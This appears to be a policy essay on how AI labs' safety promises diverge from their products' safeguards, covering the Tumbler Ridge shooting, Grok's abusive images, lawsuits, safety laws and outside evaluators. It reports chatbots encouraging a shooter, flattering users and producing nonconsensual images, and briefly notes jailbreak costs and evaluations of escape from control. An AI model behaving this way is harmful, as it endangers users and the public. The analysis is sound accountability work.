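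People who were at the school filed thirty more lawsuits in September. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports their allegation that OpenAI's investigators had found a "credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended calling the police. The plaintiffs allege that the global affairs team, which handles public relations and is led by Chris Lehane, overruled the investigators, and that Altman ratified the decision. They make the claim about Lehane's role "on information and belief", so they may not yet have direct evidence for it.

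Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the original decision. He said the investigators and the legal department report to him and public relations played no part. His statement, as Bond quotes it, doesn't name the person who made the decision. Written records of who decided and why would settle both this dispute and the one over the flattering GPT-4o update. Even by OpenAI's account, some of the staff who had discussed the messages wanted to call the police but had no power to do so themselves.

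Later reporting also concerns the chatbot's replies to the shooter. Follman (2026), in *How ChatGPT Advised the Tumbler Ridge Shooter*, quotes it as advising, "You can still be twisted. Just be clever about it." Joveski (2026), in *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons*, describes an allegation that ChatGPT engaged in graphic violent fantasies with her in the months before the attack. If so, in addition to OpenAI's failure to report a dangerous user, its product was answering her in ways the company says it trains its models to avoid. Calling the police would not have corrected the chatbot's behavior with other users.

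### The case for a high threshold

Companies have a good argument against reporting every worrying conversation. Real attackers are so rare that even an excellent detector will mostly flag innocent people.

Suppose a chatbot has 800 million users, and one in 10 million, or 80 people, poses a real threat of serious violence in a given year. If a detector caught all 80 and wrongly flagged only one in 10,000 of the other users, it would produce about 80,000 false alarms. If the company passed every flag to the police, officers would visit about 1,000 innocent people for each dangerous one. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users by February 2026, which would raise the number of both real threats and false alarms but leave the proportion the same.

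Human review improves these odds a great deal. Suppose a first reviewer clears 99% of the false alarms, a deeper investigation clears 90% of those left, and reviewers at each stage wrongly dismiss 10% of the real threats.

| Stage completed | Real threats left | False alarms left | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated flag | 80 | 80,000 | 0.1% |
| First human review | 72 | 800 | 8% |
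| Deeper investigation | 65 | 80 | 45% |

After both stages, nearly half of the remaining cases are real, but the reviewers have dismissed 15 dangerous people. The true figures could be worse, because both sets of reviewers read much the same messages and may make the same mistakes. The reviews take a modest amount of staff time. At ten minutes per case, the first review takes about 13,300 hours, which is a year of full-time work for roughly seven people. However, a real company must also review many other kinds of flag.

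The right threshold for calling the police depends on how much harm each possible mistake does. If *B* is the benefit of reporting a real threat and *C* the harm of reporting an innocent person, a report is worthwhile when the chance that the threat is real exceeds *C*/(*B* + *C*). If *B* is 100 times *C*, the company should report anyone with more than about a 1% chance of being dangerous. That includes everyone left after the first review, who have an 8% chance. If the police could prevent only a tenth of the attacks they hear about, *B* falls to ten times *C* and the threshold rises to about 9%, just too high to include that group. Reasonable people could therefore disagree about the threshold even if they agreed about the detector's accuracy.

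This argument is a better defence of OpenAI's general caution than of its decision in June 2025. The false-alarm figures apply to raw automated flags, but human reviewers had already examined Van Rootselaar's account and about a dozen staff had debated it. The chance that a case at that stage was real must have been far higher than one in 1,000, though nobody has published an estimate. OpenAI makes a related argument in a lawsuit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. It says it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The claim that it couldn't have known is harder to make about Van Rootselaar, whose account OpenAI's own employees had wanted to report.

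Human review intrudes on users' privacy even if the reviewers are accurate. In the example, strangers read the private conversations of 80,000 people who had no intention of hurting anyone. Some of those people would be novelists, and others would be describing their fears or an abusive partner. OpenAI says it limits reviewers' access and binds them to confidentiality, which reduces the risk of a leak, but someone has still read the chat. Al-Sibai reported in Futurism that many people were furious when the company disclosed in August 2025 that reviewers might report users to the police. Six months later, the public was angry that OpenAI had not made a report.

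A needless police visit can also do harm. Edelson PC's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* reports OpenAI's concern that unannounced visits could distress young people. If users expect such visits, some will stop confiding in the chatbot, including people it might have persuaded to get help.

A company can reduce these problems by having a second automated system check flags before a person reads them, and by deleting the records of people it clears. It can also set a different threshold for each action. Asking an investigator to look again harms an innocent user much less than a police visit does, so it should require much less evidence. OpenAI's December 2025 policy on police requests leaves disclosure to the company's own judgement, stating that it "may disclose user data" in emergencies, in limited circumstances (OpenAI, 2025). Eby wants Canada to set one national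 threshold for all AI companies, according to *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). That would at least take the choice away from companies, which have their reputations to consider.

If OpenAI published how many accounts it flagged, reviewed, found to be dangerous and referred to police, outsiders could put real figures into a table like the one above.

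### Grok's image editing

Reviewers of violent threats have to predict what a person will do, but a sexual image of a real person does harm as soon as someone makes and shares it. xAI had this problem with Grok's image editing in the winter of 2025–26. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* refers to the chatbot's propensity to "create nonconsensual images of adults and generate explicit images of children".

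Reviewing images afterwards is too late to protect victims of this kind of harm, and banning one user leaves the tool available to others, so the main safeguard has to stop the image before anyone sees it. A blanket refusal makes sense here, as it does for Narayanan and Kapoor's exceptions for sexual images, because a company could refuse to sexualise any photograph of a real person without blocking much legitimate use.

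A company that discovers such a problem can restrict who may use the tool or what it will produce. Allowing fewer customers to use it will probably reduce the number of abusive images, but the remaining customers can still make them. Blocking the images protects people better if the block works everywhere the model is available. To judge a restriction, testers should make the same forbidden requests before and after it takes effect, in both the chatbot's own app and the social network, and compare how often the requests succeed.

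Estimates of how many abusive images a tool has made also need care. Suppose researchers randomly sample 10,000 of two million public images and judge 300 to be abusive. That 3% rate suggests about 60,000 abusive images among the public images, with a margin of error of roughly 7,000 from sampling alone. But the estimate leaves out images users made privately, and it depends on the researchers' guesses about age and consent. The company holds the full record and could produce a much better count.

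### Older models that stay on sale

Fixing a product is harder when a lab sells several models at once, because the lab may improve its newest model but still let customers use an older one without the improvement.

GPT-4o, the model in the Raine case, is the best-documented example. Edelson PC cites results that OpenAI published when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. GPT-4o scored 100% for safely handling requests for self-harm instructions when tested on single questions, but only 73.5% in conversations with several turns. The family alleges that OpenAI then deliberately kept GPT-4o on the market, knowing that users, especially minors, remained exposed to this weakness.

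From that August, OpenAI had its own evidence that an older model, GPT-4o, failed a test of this kind more than a quarter of the time. The test may have used unusually difficult cases, so the lower score doesn't mean that GPT-4o gave unsafe answers in a quarter of ordinary conversations about self-harm. Adam had died four months before the results came out, so they also don't show what OpenAI knew while he was using the model.

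Labs have legitimate reasons to keep an old model available. Businesses build products around a particular version's behaviour, and a sudden change can break them. Some users also become attached to a model, and removing it may distress the most dependent of them. A lab can partly address these concerns by keeping the old model and adding newer product-level safeguards around it. For example, it might send any conversation about self-harm to the newest model, whichever one the customer had chosen.

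A small share of conversations with an old model can cause much of the harm. Suppose that 95% of conversations use a new model that fails badly once in 10,000 conversations, and 5% use an old one that fails badly once in 400. The old model then produces about 57% of the serious failures. The public would learn very little about those failures from a safety score for the new model alone.

A careful lab would therefore run each new safety test on every model it still sells, publish the scores side by side, and set a deadline for fixing or withdrawing any model that fails. This works only while the lab controls the model. Once it releases a model's files for public download, it can publish a safer version and stop offering the old one, but people can keep using the copies they already have.

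## Reporting to outsiders and being checked by them

People outside a lab can't see its logs, launch records or classifier thresholds. To compare a stated priority with the safeguards in a product, they have to piece together other evidence:

| Source | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| System card | Which tests the company ran and the results it published | The company writes it, usually about the model and not the product |
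| Rating | How companies compare on public evidence | It measures openness as much as safety |
| Lawsuit | Internal documents and sworn testimony, if the case gets that far | A complaint gives only one side's allegations |
| Independent evaluator | Whether private evidence supports a public claim | The company controls access and may redact the report |
| Test of the product | What a user gets on the day of the test | A small test misses rare failures |

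### Late and missing system cards

A system card is most useful on the day people start using the model. In 2025 Google, OpenAI and xAI each released a prominent model without one.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March and published a short model card about three weeks later. The company said the first release was experimental and that a card would follow when the model became generally available. But the public was already using the model and faced the same risks whatever Google called the release. Sixty British politicians later accused Google of breaking the openness promises it made at the Seoul summit, while Google said it was keeping them.

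OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to developers in April and said it would not publish a separate system card because the model was not a frontier model. That is a fair argument about catastrophic risks, since a lab that has already tested a stronger model may learn little by repeating the tests on a weaker one, but a poor one about everyday harms, because a less capable model can still handle a distressed user worse than its predecessor did. In May OpenAI added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT and opened a web page of safety scores for its models, which gave outsiders some figures but not a full account of the testing.

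xAI released Grok 4 in July, a day after Grok's "MechaHitler" posts, and published a card about six weeks later. An adviser to the company said it had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but until August nobody outside could see the results. Safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised the omission. They worked for competitors, but anyone could confirm that the card was missing.

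By 2026 the large American labs usually published a card at launch, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.3-Codex and Google did for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gaps now occur more often in updates and finished products, such as the February version of Deep Think and most of the agents in Staufer's index.

The cards also leave out some kinds of evidence. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute found that no company had run human uplift trials on the flagship models it examined. In these trials, some people attempt a dangerous task with the model's help and others without it. Almost no company had obtained a truly independent review of its safety tests. Only OpenAI disclosed when outside testing took place relative to use by its own staff, and it indicated that the testing finished only after "some period of broad internal use".

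### Grades from the AI Safety Index

For its Summer 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute collected evidence on nine companies up to June 3 and sorted it into 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts in AI and its governance then graded the companies, with each expert grading the areas they knew best. Each company's overall score is the average of its scores in the six areas.

| Company | Overall grade | Score | Current harms |
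|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D- |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | C- |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | D- |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F |

The institute gives OpenAI a C in its table but a C+ in one passage. The C fits OpenAI's score better, because a C+ starts at 2.3 on the institute's scale.

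For someone choosing a chatbot for a teenager, the current harms grade is a better place to start than the overall grade, because current harms make up only a sixth of the overall score. If OpenAI's current harms grade fell from a C to an F, its overall score would drop by about a third of a point, and its overall grade would fall only from a C to a C-.

Even the current harms grade is a rough guide to a product's safeguards. Four of its nine indicators are benchmarks, which mainly test the model, and another covers military use. The institute concedes that the benchmarks and documented incidents it relies on probably understate real harm. The reviewers also considered lawsuits, including the Raine family's, so the grades partly reflect allegations that no court has ruled on.

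The institute also concluded that safety rhetoric "outpaces revealed behavior" at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI. It compared leaders' reassuring public messages with their companies' commercial conduct and positions on new laws. A company that praises regulation in speeches while lobbying against it is inconsistent, but this doesn't show that a particular filter in its chatbot is weaker than the company promised. The finding is therefore a good reason to check a lab's claims, though only weak evidence of how any single check will turn out.

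The institute's campaigning also affects the grades. One indicator records whether a company endorsed a statement the institute organised in October 2025, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until certain conditions are met. Another credits companies for answering the institute's survey. One of the seven reviewers, Sneha Revanur, runs Encode, the advocacy group that took the Midas Project's side against OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex. The institute says it chose reviewers without conflicts of interest, and it publishes the evidence they saw, so readers can disagree with the grades. But it keeps individual grades confidential and lets reviewers weight the indicators as they like, so readers can't see how much one harsh or generous reviewer changed a result.

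### The state lawsuits against OpenAI

Ten American states sued OpenAI between June and October 2026, largely over its public statements about safety. Florida was the first to sue, on June 1. Its Attorney General cites OpenAI's statement that safety is "core to our mission", the company's posts telling parents that ChatGPT is suitable for teenagers, and advertisements in which people use ChatGPT to run a farm or plan their own care. The state alleges that OpenAI knew ChatGPT often gave false or dangerous information, and that the company claimed to test the product adequately while undermining safety for profit.

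Consumer-protection law applies to these statements because OpenAI made them while selling a product. To show deception under Florida's law, the state has to prove three things:

1. OpenAI made a claim, left something out or followed a practice in the course of trade.
2. This was "likely to mislead the consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances".
3. It worked to the consumer's detriment.

To win a civil penalty of up to $10,000 per violation, Florida must also show that OpenAI knew or should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. The state does not have to prove that ChatGPT caused a particular death, which would be much harder, although it must prove causation for its separate negligence claims. The size of any penalty would depend heavily on how the court counted violations. For one misleading advertisement that reached 10,000 customers, the maximum would be $10,000 if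 the court counted advertisements and $100 million if it counted customers.

The two sides will probably disagree most about the second point. Courts often treat very general praise of a product as opinion that no reasonable customer would rely on, and OpenAI could make this argument about its mission statement. A specific claim about protections for teenagers is easier to attack, because a court can compare it with what the product did. This difference gives companies an incentive to keep their promises vague. Florida also objects that the advertisements don't mention ChatGPT's errors. ChatGPT carries a notice that it can make mistakes, so the court may have to decide whether a warning inside the product makes up for the lack of one in the advertisements.

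On October 14, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes the main charge as unfounded claims of safety, particularly to parents. The states say several things gave a false impression of care, including OpenAI's nonprofit origins, its unfulfilled pledge of computing power for safety research, and the 12+ and 13+ age ratings it claimed for its app.

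Texas followed with a lawsuit on October 23 under its consumer-protection law and a law on children's online safety, according to Bot Mutiny's *Texas Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over ChatGPT* (2026). WBAP's *Paxton Sues OpenAI And Sam Altman Over Suicide Claims* (2026) reports that the state wants a ban on ChatGPT for minors in Texas, $10,000 per violation and independent safety reviews.

The ten suits draw on fewer than ten separate investigations. The eight October states share the same lawyers, and Bernard and Hendrix found large identical passages in their complaints. Texas also repeats some of Florida's wording, including the charge that ChatGPT "functions unreliably while falsely representing that reliability". Politics may also have influenced the choice of target. Klibanoff (2026) notes in *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI* that Elon Musk, whose company competes with OpenAI, was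 funding the Texas attorney general's campaign for the US Senate. None of this makes the allegations false, but the number of suits adds little to the evidence in any one of them.

OpenAI said it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) notes that the allegations in the eight suits may all concern events before August, when the company introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. If so, the new version would help OpenAI argue against a court order to change the product, but it wouldn't excuse earlier statements that were false when made.

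That same week, four people filed new lawsuits in San Francisco alleging that OpenAI's products had harmed them, and a mother and her two children proposed a class action over the company's use of children's data.

No court appears to have ruled on the merits of the state suits by early December 2026. If the suits survive OpenAI's first challenges, the states can demand internal documents, which is how New Mexico obtained the messages about parental controls at Meta. The states may also settle. In August, Meta agreed to stronger child-safety measures in an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state. Such a settlement can change a product without anyone establishing whether the company deceived its customers.

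### The California suit against five labs

In November 2026, four advocacy groups filed suit in San Francisco against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, xAI's parent company. The groups ask for a court order rather than damages in the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*. California's unfair competition law covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, but private plaintiffs normally have to show that they lost money or property because of the practice. That could be difficult for groups whose main concern is a future catastrophe.

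The states accuse OpenAI of making its product sound safer than it was, but the California groups begin by quoting the labs' warnings and agreeing with them. They cite Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that AI will go "really, really badly", and a statement in Anthropic's share registration documents that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. They argue that companies that believe this and have no reliable way to control their systems should not be allowed to continue as they are.

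A lab could in principle lose both kinds of case, because it can be frank about the dangers of future AI while misleading people about the chatbot it sells today. But if a company's candid warnings become the main evidence against it, its lawyers will probably advise it to publish fewer.

### What the framework laws require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, made parts of the voluntary safety framework mandatory. Large developers of frontier models must publish a framework, follow it, and explain any major change within 30 days. When they release a new frontier model or substantially change one, they must also publish a report summarising their assessments of catastrophic risk and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A lab that releases such a model without a report risks a penalty of up to $1 million.

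New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and has similar requirements for published frameworks. It gives companies 72 hours to report a serious safety incident to the state, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California.

The European Union's code of practice is voluntary, but following it is one way for a company to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. A company that signs the safety chapter agrees to write a safety framework and to send regulators a report on each model that poses systemic risks, meaning risks on the scale of a whole society. It only has to publish summaries of these documents, and only where they are needed to deal with those risks, so regulators learn more than the public does.

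These laws are mostly about catastrophes. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as an attack with a biological weapon. The act also forbids companies from making false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how they manage it. That ban normally wouldn't cover a false statement about how ChatGPT treats a depressed teenager, even if thousands of families relied on it. The EU code is slightly more relevant to everyday products because it covers harmful manipulation, but also only on a large scale.

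There is a reasonable case for limiting the laws in this way, because older laws already forbid deceptive advertising and dangerous products, whereas few dealt with an AI system that could help someone attack a city. California also has a separate law requiring operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. But because of SB 53's limits, a company can comply fully with it and still have weak safeguards for ordinary users, so saying that it follows its published framework does not answer the states' complaints.

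### METR's access at Anthropic

Much of the evidence that would settle these disputes is confidential. On October 15, 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that the company had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". Anthropic said it couldn't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help malicious people or was commercially sensitive. Instead, outside evaluators would see the evidence and publish their conclusions.

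*Safety claims are becoming legal claims (Anthropic and AP)* (Neely, 2026) summarises the terms of METR's access to Anthropic. Six METR staff have company hardware, office space and access to internal tools. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can require redactions in categories set beforehand, and it decides what belongs in those categories. METR can say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified.

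At least one of METR's reports on Anthropic that autumn came out under different terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under an older agreement that let Anthropic veto publication or redact any part. They saw only the company's internal risk report. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change any conclusions.

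METR's evaluators saw far more for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and Anthropic could redact any non-public information. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, though METR could publish its main conclusions and explain where they depended on redacted material. This right to redact is broader than the one Neely describes, perhaps because METR had started the work in August, two months before the announcement.

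Even so, METR's access gave the public information it couldn't have got otherwise. In August Anthropic had said publicly that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though by less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that it "seems plausible" the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement matched Anthropic's best estimate but sounded more certain than the private one.

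In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. METR also thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Readers have to take much of this on trust. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details could show other labs how to speed up. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* also discloses that the evaluators' need for strong working relationships with companies affected the project's design, which included a "silent exit option" for participants.

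OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research and two other groups on November 16. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of groups but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access Altman had pledged in September. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal. OpenAI may request redactions to protect confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

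These evaluators mostly study whether models might escape control, speed up AI research or help someone make a weapon. Nobody in these arrangements appears to be assigned to check how Claude or ChatGPT treats lonely teenagers.

### Checking one claim against one product

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators start from a company's safety claims and try to verify or falsify them. Someone with no special access can do a simpler version of this, for example with the statement OpenAI made on October 14, 2026 in reply to the eight states, which *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) quotes at length.

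1. **Copy the exact words and split them up.** OpenAI listed "parental controls, break reminders and age-appropriate model protections that exist today", which makes three claims to check. It also called its protections "industry-leading", but testing that would mean testing rival products as well.
2. **Write down what a reasonable reader would expect before looking at the evidence.** A parent would probably expect a fourteen-year-old who uses ChatGPT to get all three protections, and expect them to work nearly every time. OpenAI also said that "no system can be perfect", so one failure would not contradict the statement.
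3. **Look for conditions.** At first, parental controls required linked accounts, and the extra protections for minors required the system to recognise the user as under 18. If these conditions still hold, many teenagers will get less than the parent in step 2 expects.
4. **Match the evidence to the product and date.** Florida sued in June, before ChatGPT for Teens existed, so its complaint can't show how that version works. Common Sense Media, a group that campaigns on children's use of media, examined the newer product. Fortune reports that in October it found that some of the protections "don't work as intended".
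5. **Try the product.** A parent can link a test account, change a setting and see whether it stays changed, or hold a long and harmless conversation to see whether a break reminder appears. Even if a protection works in 20 tries out of 20, it could still be failing up to about 14% of the time, at the usual 95% confidence level.
6. **Read the company's reply.** OpenAI promised to "build additional safeguards". A reply to the particular failures Common Sense Media found would be more useful, especially if it gave the date of any fix.
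7. **Choose the narrowest conclusion that fits.** Evidence that a protection exists doesn't establish that it works, and evidence of one failure doesn't establish that it usually fails.

OpenAI's claim that these protections exist holds up fairly well, since Common Sense Media was testing safeguards the company had built. It is more doubtful that they work as well as a parent would expect. If they often fail for teenagers whom ChatGPT has correctly identified, OpenAI's product diverges from its statement. If they fail mainly when a teenager claims to be an adult, whether the statement is fair depends on how clearly OpenAI told parents about that limit. Failure rates for each kind of account would show which case is closer to the truth.

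## Deciding which explanation fits a case

Comparing a lab's statement with its product can show that the two diverge, but not why. The cause matters because a lab that addresses the wrong cause will probably have the same problem again.

Launch pressure, siloing and model-level framing all concern how a company organises its work. Labs and their critics offer five other explanations: that competition leaves the company little choice, that no known safeguard is fully reliable, that the company deliberately put adults' freedom ahead of caution, that its promises covered only catastrophes and the incident wasn't one, and that it never meant what it said.

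Much of the evidence fits several explanations equally well. You would expect a hurried test from a company under launch pressure, and also from one that doesn't care about safety. Evidence is more useful when it is likely under one explanation and unlikely under another. Suppose a reader thinks siloing and insincerity are equally likely, then sees a memo in which an executive tells staff to leave a known danger out of a system card. If such memos exist at 20% of insincere companies and 1% of merely siloed ones, the reader should now think insincerity is 20 times as likely as siloing.

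| Explanation | What you would expect to see | What would count against it | Cases that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch pressure | Testing shrinks as a date approaches | The same gap in a release with no deadline | GPT-4o's launch in 2024 |
| Siloing | Some staff know of the risk but have no set way to change the product | The warning reaches a decision-maker, who rejects it | OpenAI's research on emotional reliance |
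| Model-level framing | The model does well in tests, and the product fails because of its prompts, memory or tools | The model fails in the same way by itself | Grok's antisemitic posts; agents without system cards |
| Competition | Labs loosen similar rules at about the same time | Labs in the same race have much stronger safeguards | The weakened pause pledges; the Code Orange memo |
| Technical limits | Every lab has similar failures despite serious effort | A rival already uses something that works better | Kimi K3.1 Pro; ChatGPT's long conversations |
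| Choice for adult freedom | The company defends the choice openly and protects minors more strictly | The weakness also affects minors, or nobody made a choice | The Replika dispute; erotic conversations for adults |
| Difference of subject | Safeguards are strong against weapons and weak in everyday use | The company breaks a promise about catastrophic risk | The Raine case; the flattering GPT-4o update |
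| Insincerity | Private assessments contradict public statements | The company publishes damaging facts or gives up money for safety | None established; alleged in the state lawsuits |

Several cases could go in more than one row. The flattering update, for example, also fits siloing, because OpenAI's research on emotional reliance had not reached its launch process. The Tumbler Ridge case fits none of the three organisational causes well. Staff who saw the danger reported it to managers, who applied a high threshold for calling the police. That looks more like a deliberate choice, although one more about privacy and false alarms than about adults' freedom.

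### Two kinds of decoupling

The sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* that organisations adopt many of their formal rules and departments because outsiders expect them, whether or not they help with the work. Having the right policies makes an organisation look responsible, which brings it money and support. But following every rule closely can interfere with the work, and different outsiders may want conflicting rules. Organisations therefore allow their daily activities to differ from their formal structure, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. Organisations also tend to avoid close inspection because it would create a record of the gap.

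Meyer and Rowan expected organisations in one industry to look alike on paper and differ in practice. AI labs fit this description fairly well. Their safety frameworks share a common structure, as Gallagher notes, but the safeguards in their products vary widely. Decoupling doesn't require anyone to lie. People in a decoupled organisation generally assume their colleagues are doing their jobs and try to make things work, and Meyer and Rowan called the resulting good faith "in no way fraudulent".

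Bromley and Powell (2012) distinguished two kinds of decoupling in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*. In one, policy–practice decoupling, an organisation adopts a policy but doesn't carry it out. Westphal and Zajac studied an example in *Explaining Institutional Decoupling*. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, large American companies were under pressure to show that they could control their managers. Some announced plans to buy back their own shares but largely didn't carry them out.

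In means–ends decoupling, the organisation carries out the policy, but the policy doesn't serve its goal. A hospital might record how many patients it treats but never find out how many it cures. OpenAI's launch tests in April 2025 had the same problem, because none of them measured sycophancy. xAI's release of Grok Code Fast 1 looks more like policy–practice decoupling, if xAI's limit on lying covered coding models.

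Bromley and Powell think that means–ends decoupling is now the more common and more consequential kind. It makes organisations more complex, keeps them constantly reforming and often diverts resources from their main goals. The labs keep rewriting their frameworks, which could be a sign of this kind of decoupling, though new capabilities also give them good reasons to rewrite.

If a company isn't carrying out its policy, enforcement should help. An auditor could check what the company does, or a regulator could fine it. But enforcement does little when the policy itself doesn't serve its goal. Gallagher points out that an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed its legally required framework, because the framework is easy to satisfy. In such cases the company needs a better policy, and somebody has to measure whether users are safer in order to develop one.

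Gallagher would no longer let the labs write the rules, and cites American accounting as a model. There, an expert nonprofit writes the standards that companies must follow, and a federal regulator oversees the nonprofit. Gallagher also cites a contrary argument by the policy writer Dean Ball, who thinks the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards.

The two remedies can also work against each other. Wijen (2014) examined voluntary standards, such as eco-labels, in areas where outsiders can't easily see what companies do or what effect it has (*Means versus Ends in Opaque Institutional Fields*). To stop companies from adopting a standard only for show, its designers write concrete, uniform rules and attach strong incentives. But uniform rules are a poor fit for complicated problems and leave companies little room for judgement, so companies may comply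 better yet make less progress towards the standard's goal.

If a law required every chatbot to show a crisis line whenever a user mentioned suicide, inspectors could easily check compliance, and every company might comply. But a user who had seen the message fifty times might stop reading it, and the company would have less reason to try something better. Wijen's argument is theoretical and uses sustainability standards only as an illustration, so it doesn't show how large this effect would be for AI. Wijen suggests reducing the conflict between complying with a rule and achieving its goal by encouraging companies to adopt the goal as their own and by writing narrower rules for particular settings.

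Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, found signs of both kinds of decoupling in technology companies. They interviewed 25 people, most of whom worked on AI ethics. These workers said that engineers and product managers were usually friendly to their aims, but that they lacked the authority and resources to get their recommendations carried out. They faced three main obstacles:

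- Companies organised their work around product launches, so anything that might delay one was at risk of being dropped.
- Companies rewarded measurable results, and the benefits of ethics work were hard to measure.
- Frequent reorganisations broke up the working relationships that ethics staff depended on.

The first obstacle amounts to launch pressure, and the second resembles OpenAI's difficulty weighing a measured gain against a tester's unease. The interviewees' companies had from about 6,000 to hundreds of thousands of employees, and most were larger and older than the AI labs were then. The interviews make organisational causes more plausible in general, but they can't show what happened at a particular lab.

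### Whether competition is enough

If one lab spends three more months on safety and its rivals don't, it may lose customers, staff and investors. On this view, even a well-organised company with sincere leaders would have weaker safeguards than it promised, and only rules that bind every lab would help. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that voluntary commitments erode this way because one lab's weaker standards give the others a market incentive to follow. Karnofsky's account of the pressure on Anthropic's risk assessments is consistent with this.

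Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta also gradually reversed their bans on military uses of their models between 2024 and 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute. Similar changes at four companies in two years suggest a common cause, which could be competition for defence contracts or a change in the political climate.

Competition often causes launch pressure, so the two are often not alternative explanations. For example, a lab may set its launch date because it expects a rival to release soon. Competition could replace the organisational explanations only if it produced much the same gap between stated priorities and product safeguards however a lab divided its work and ran its tests.

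That is hard to reconcile with how much the labs differ. In July 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI tested four models under identical conditions to measure what an attacker would have to spend to reliably get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) reports that xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be made to give this help for under $300, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the testing. Whitehead's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (2026) describes large differences in how models behave as agents, with open-weight models doing worst. The AI Safety Index's grades for current harms also range from B- to F.

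Other industries show a similar pattern. In *Faking It or Muddling Through*, Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012) studied social responsibility policies at 17 multinational companies, using 359 interviews with executives and outsiders. They compared companies of similar size within the same industry, and each group included at least one that carried out its policies and one that mostly didn't. Companies facing the same outside pressures still behaved differently, depending partly on how their managers saw the company's interests and how much those managers agreed with one another.

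A defender of the competition argument can reply that competing labs could face quite different incentives because their customers and products differ. A lab that sells mainly to businesses could lose contracts if its model leaked dangerous information, whereas a lab with a consumer chatbot could lose users if it refused too often. A lab that is behind may also feel more pressure than the leader.

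The reply works well for everyday harms. ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users include many lonely and distressed people, and a tool for programmers will have fewer such users. It works less well for FAR.AI's results, because every lab has about the same reason to refuse to help with a weapon, whoever its customers are. Google, whose model's safeguards were easy to break, could also afford better protection.

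In at least one case, the timing is evidence against competition as the explanation. OpenAI's staff were arguing about emotional dependence in 2020, two years before ChatGPT and the race that followed it, and the company assigned nobody to study the problem. Competition may help explain why OpenAI took so long to correct this omission, but not how it began.

### How reliable the best safeguards are

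Every lab's safeguards fail sometimes, so some incidents would happen even at a company that did everything it promised. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that the institute's testers found vulnerabilities in every system they examined.

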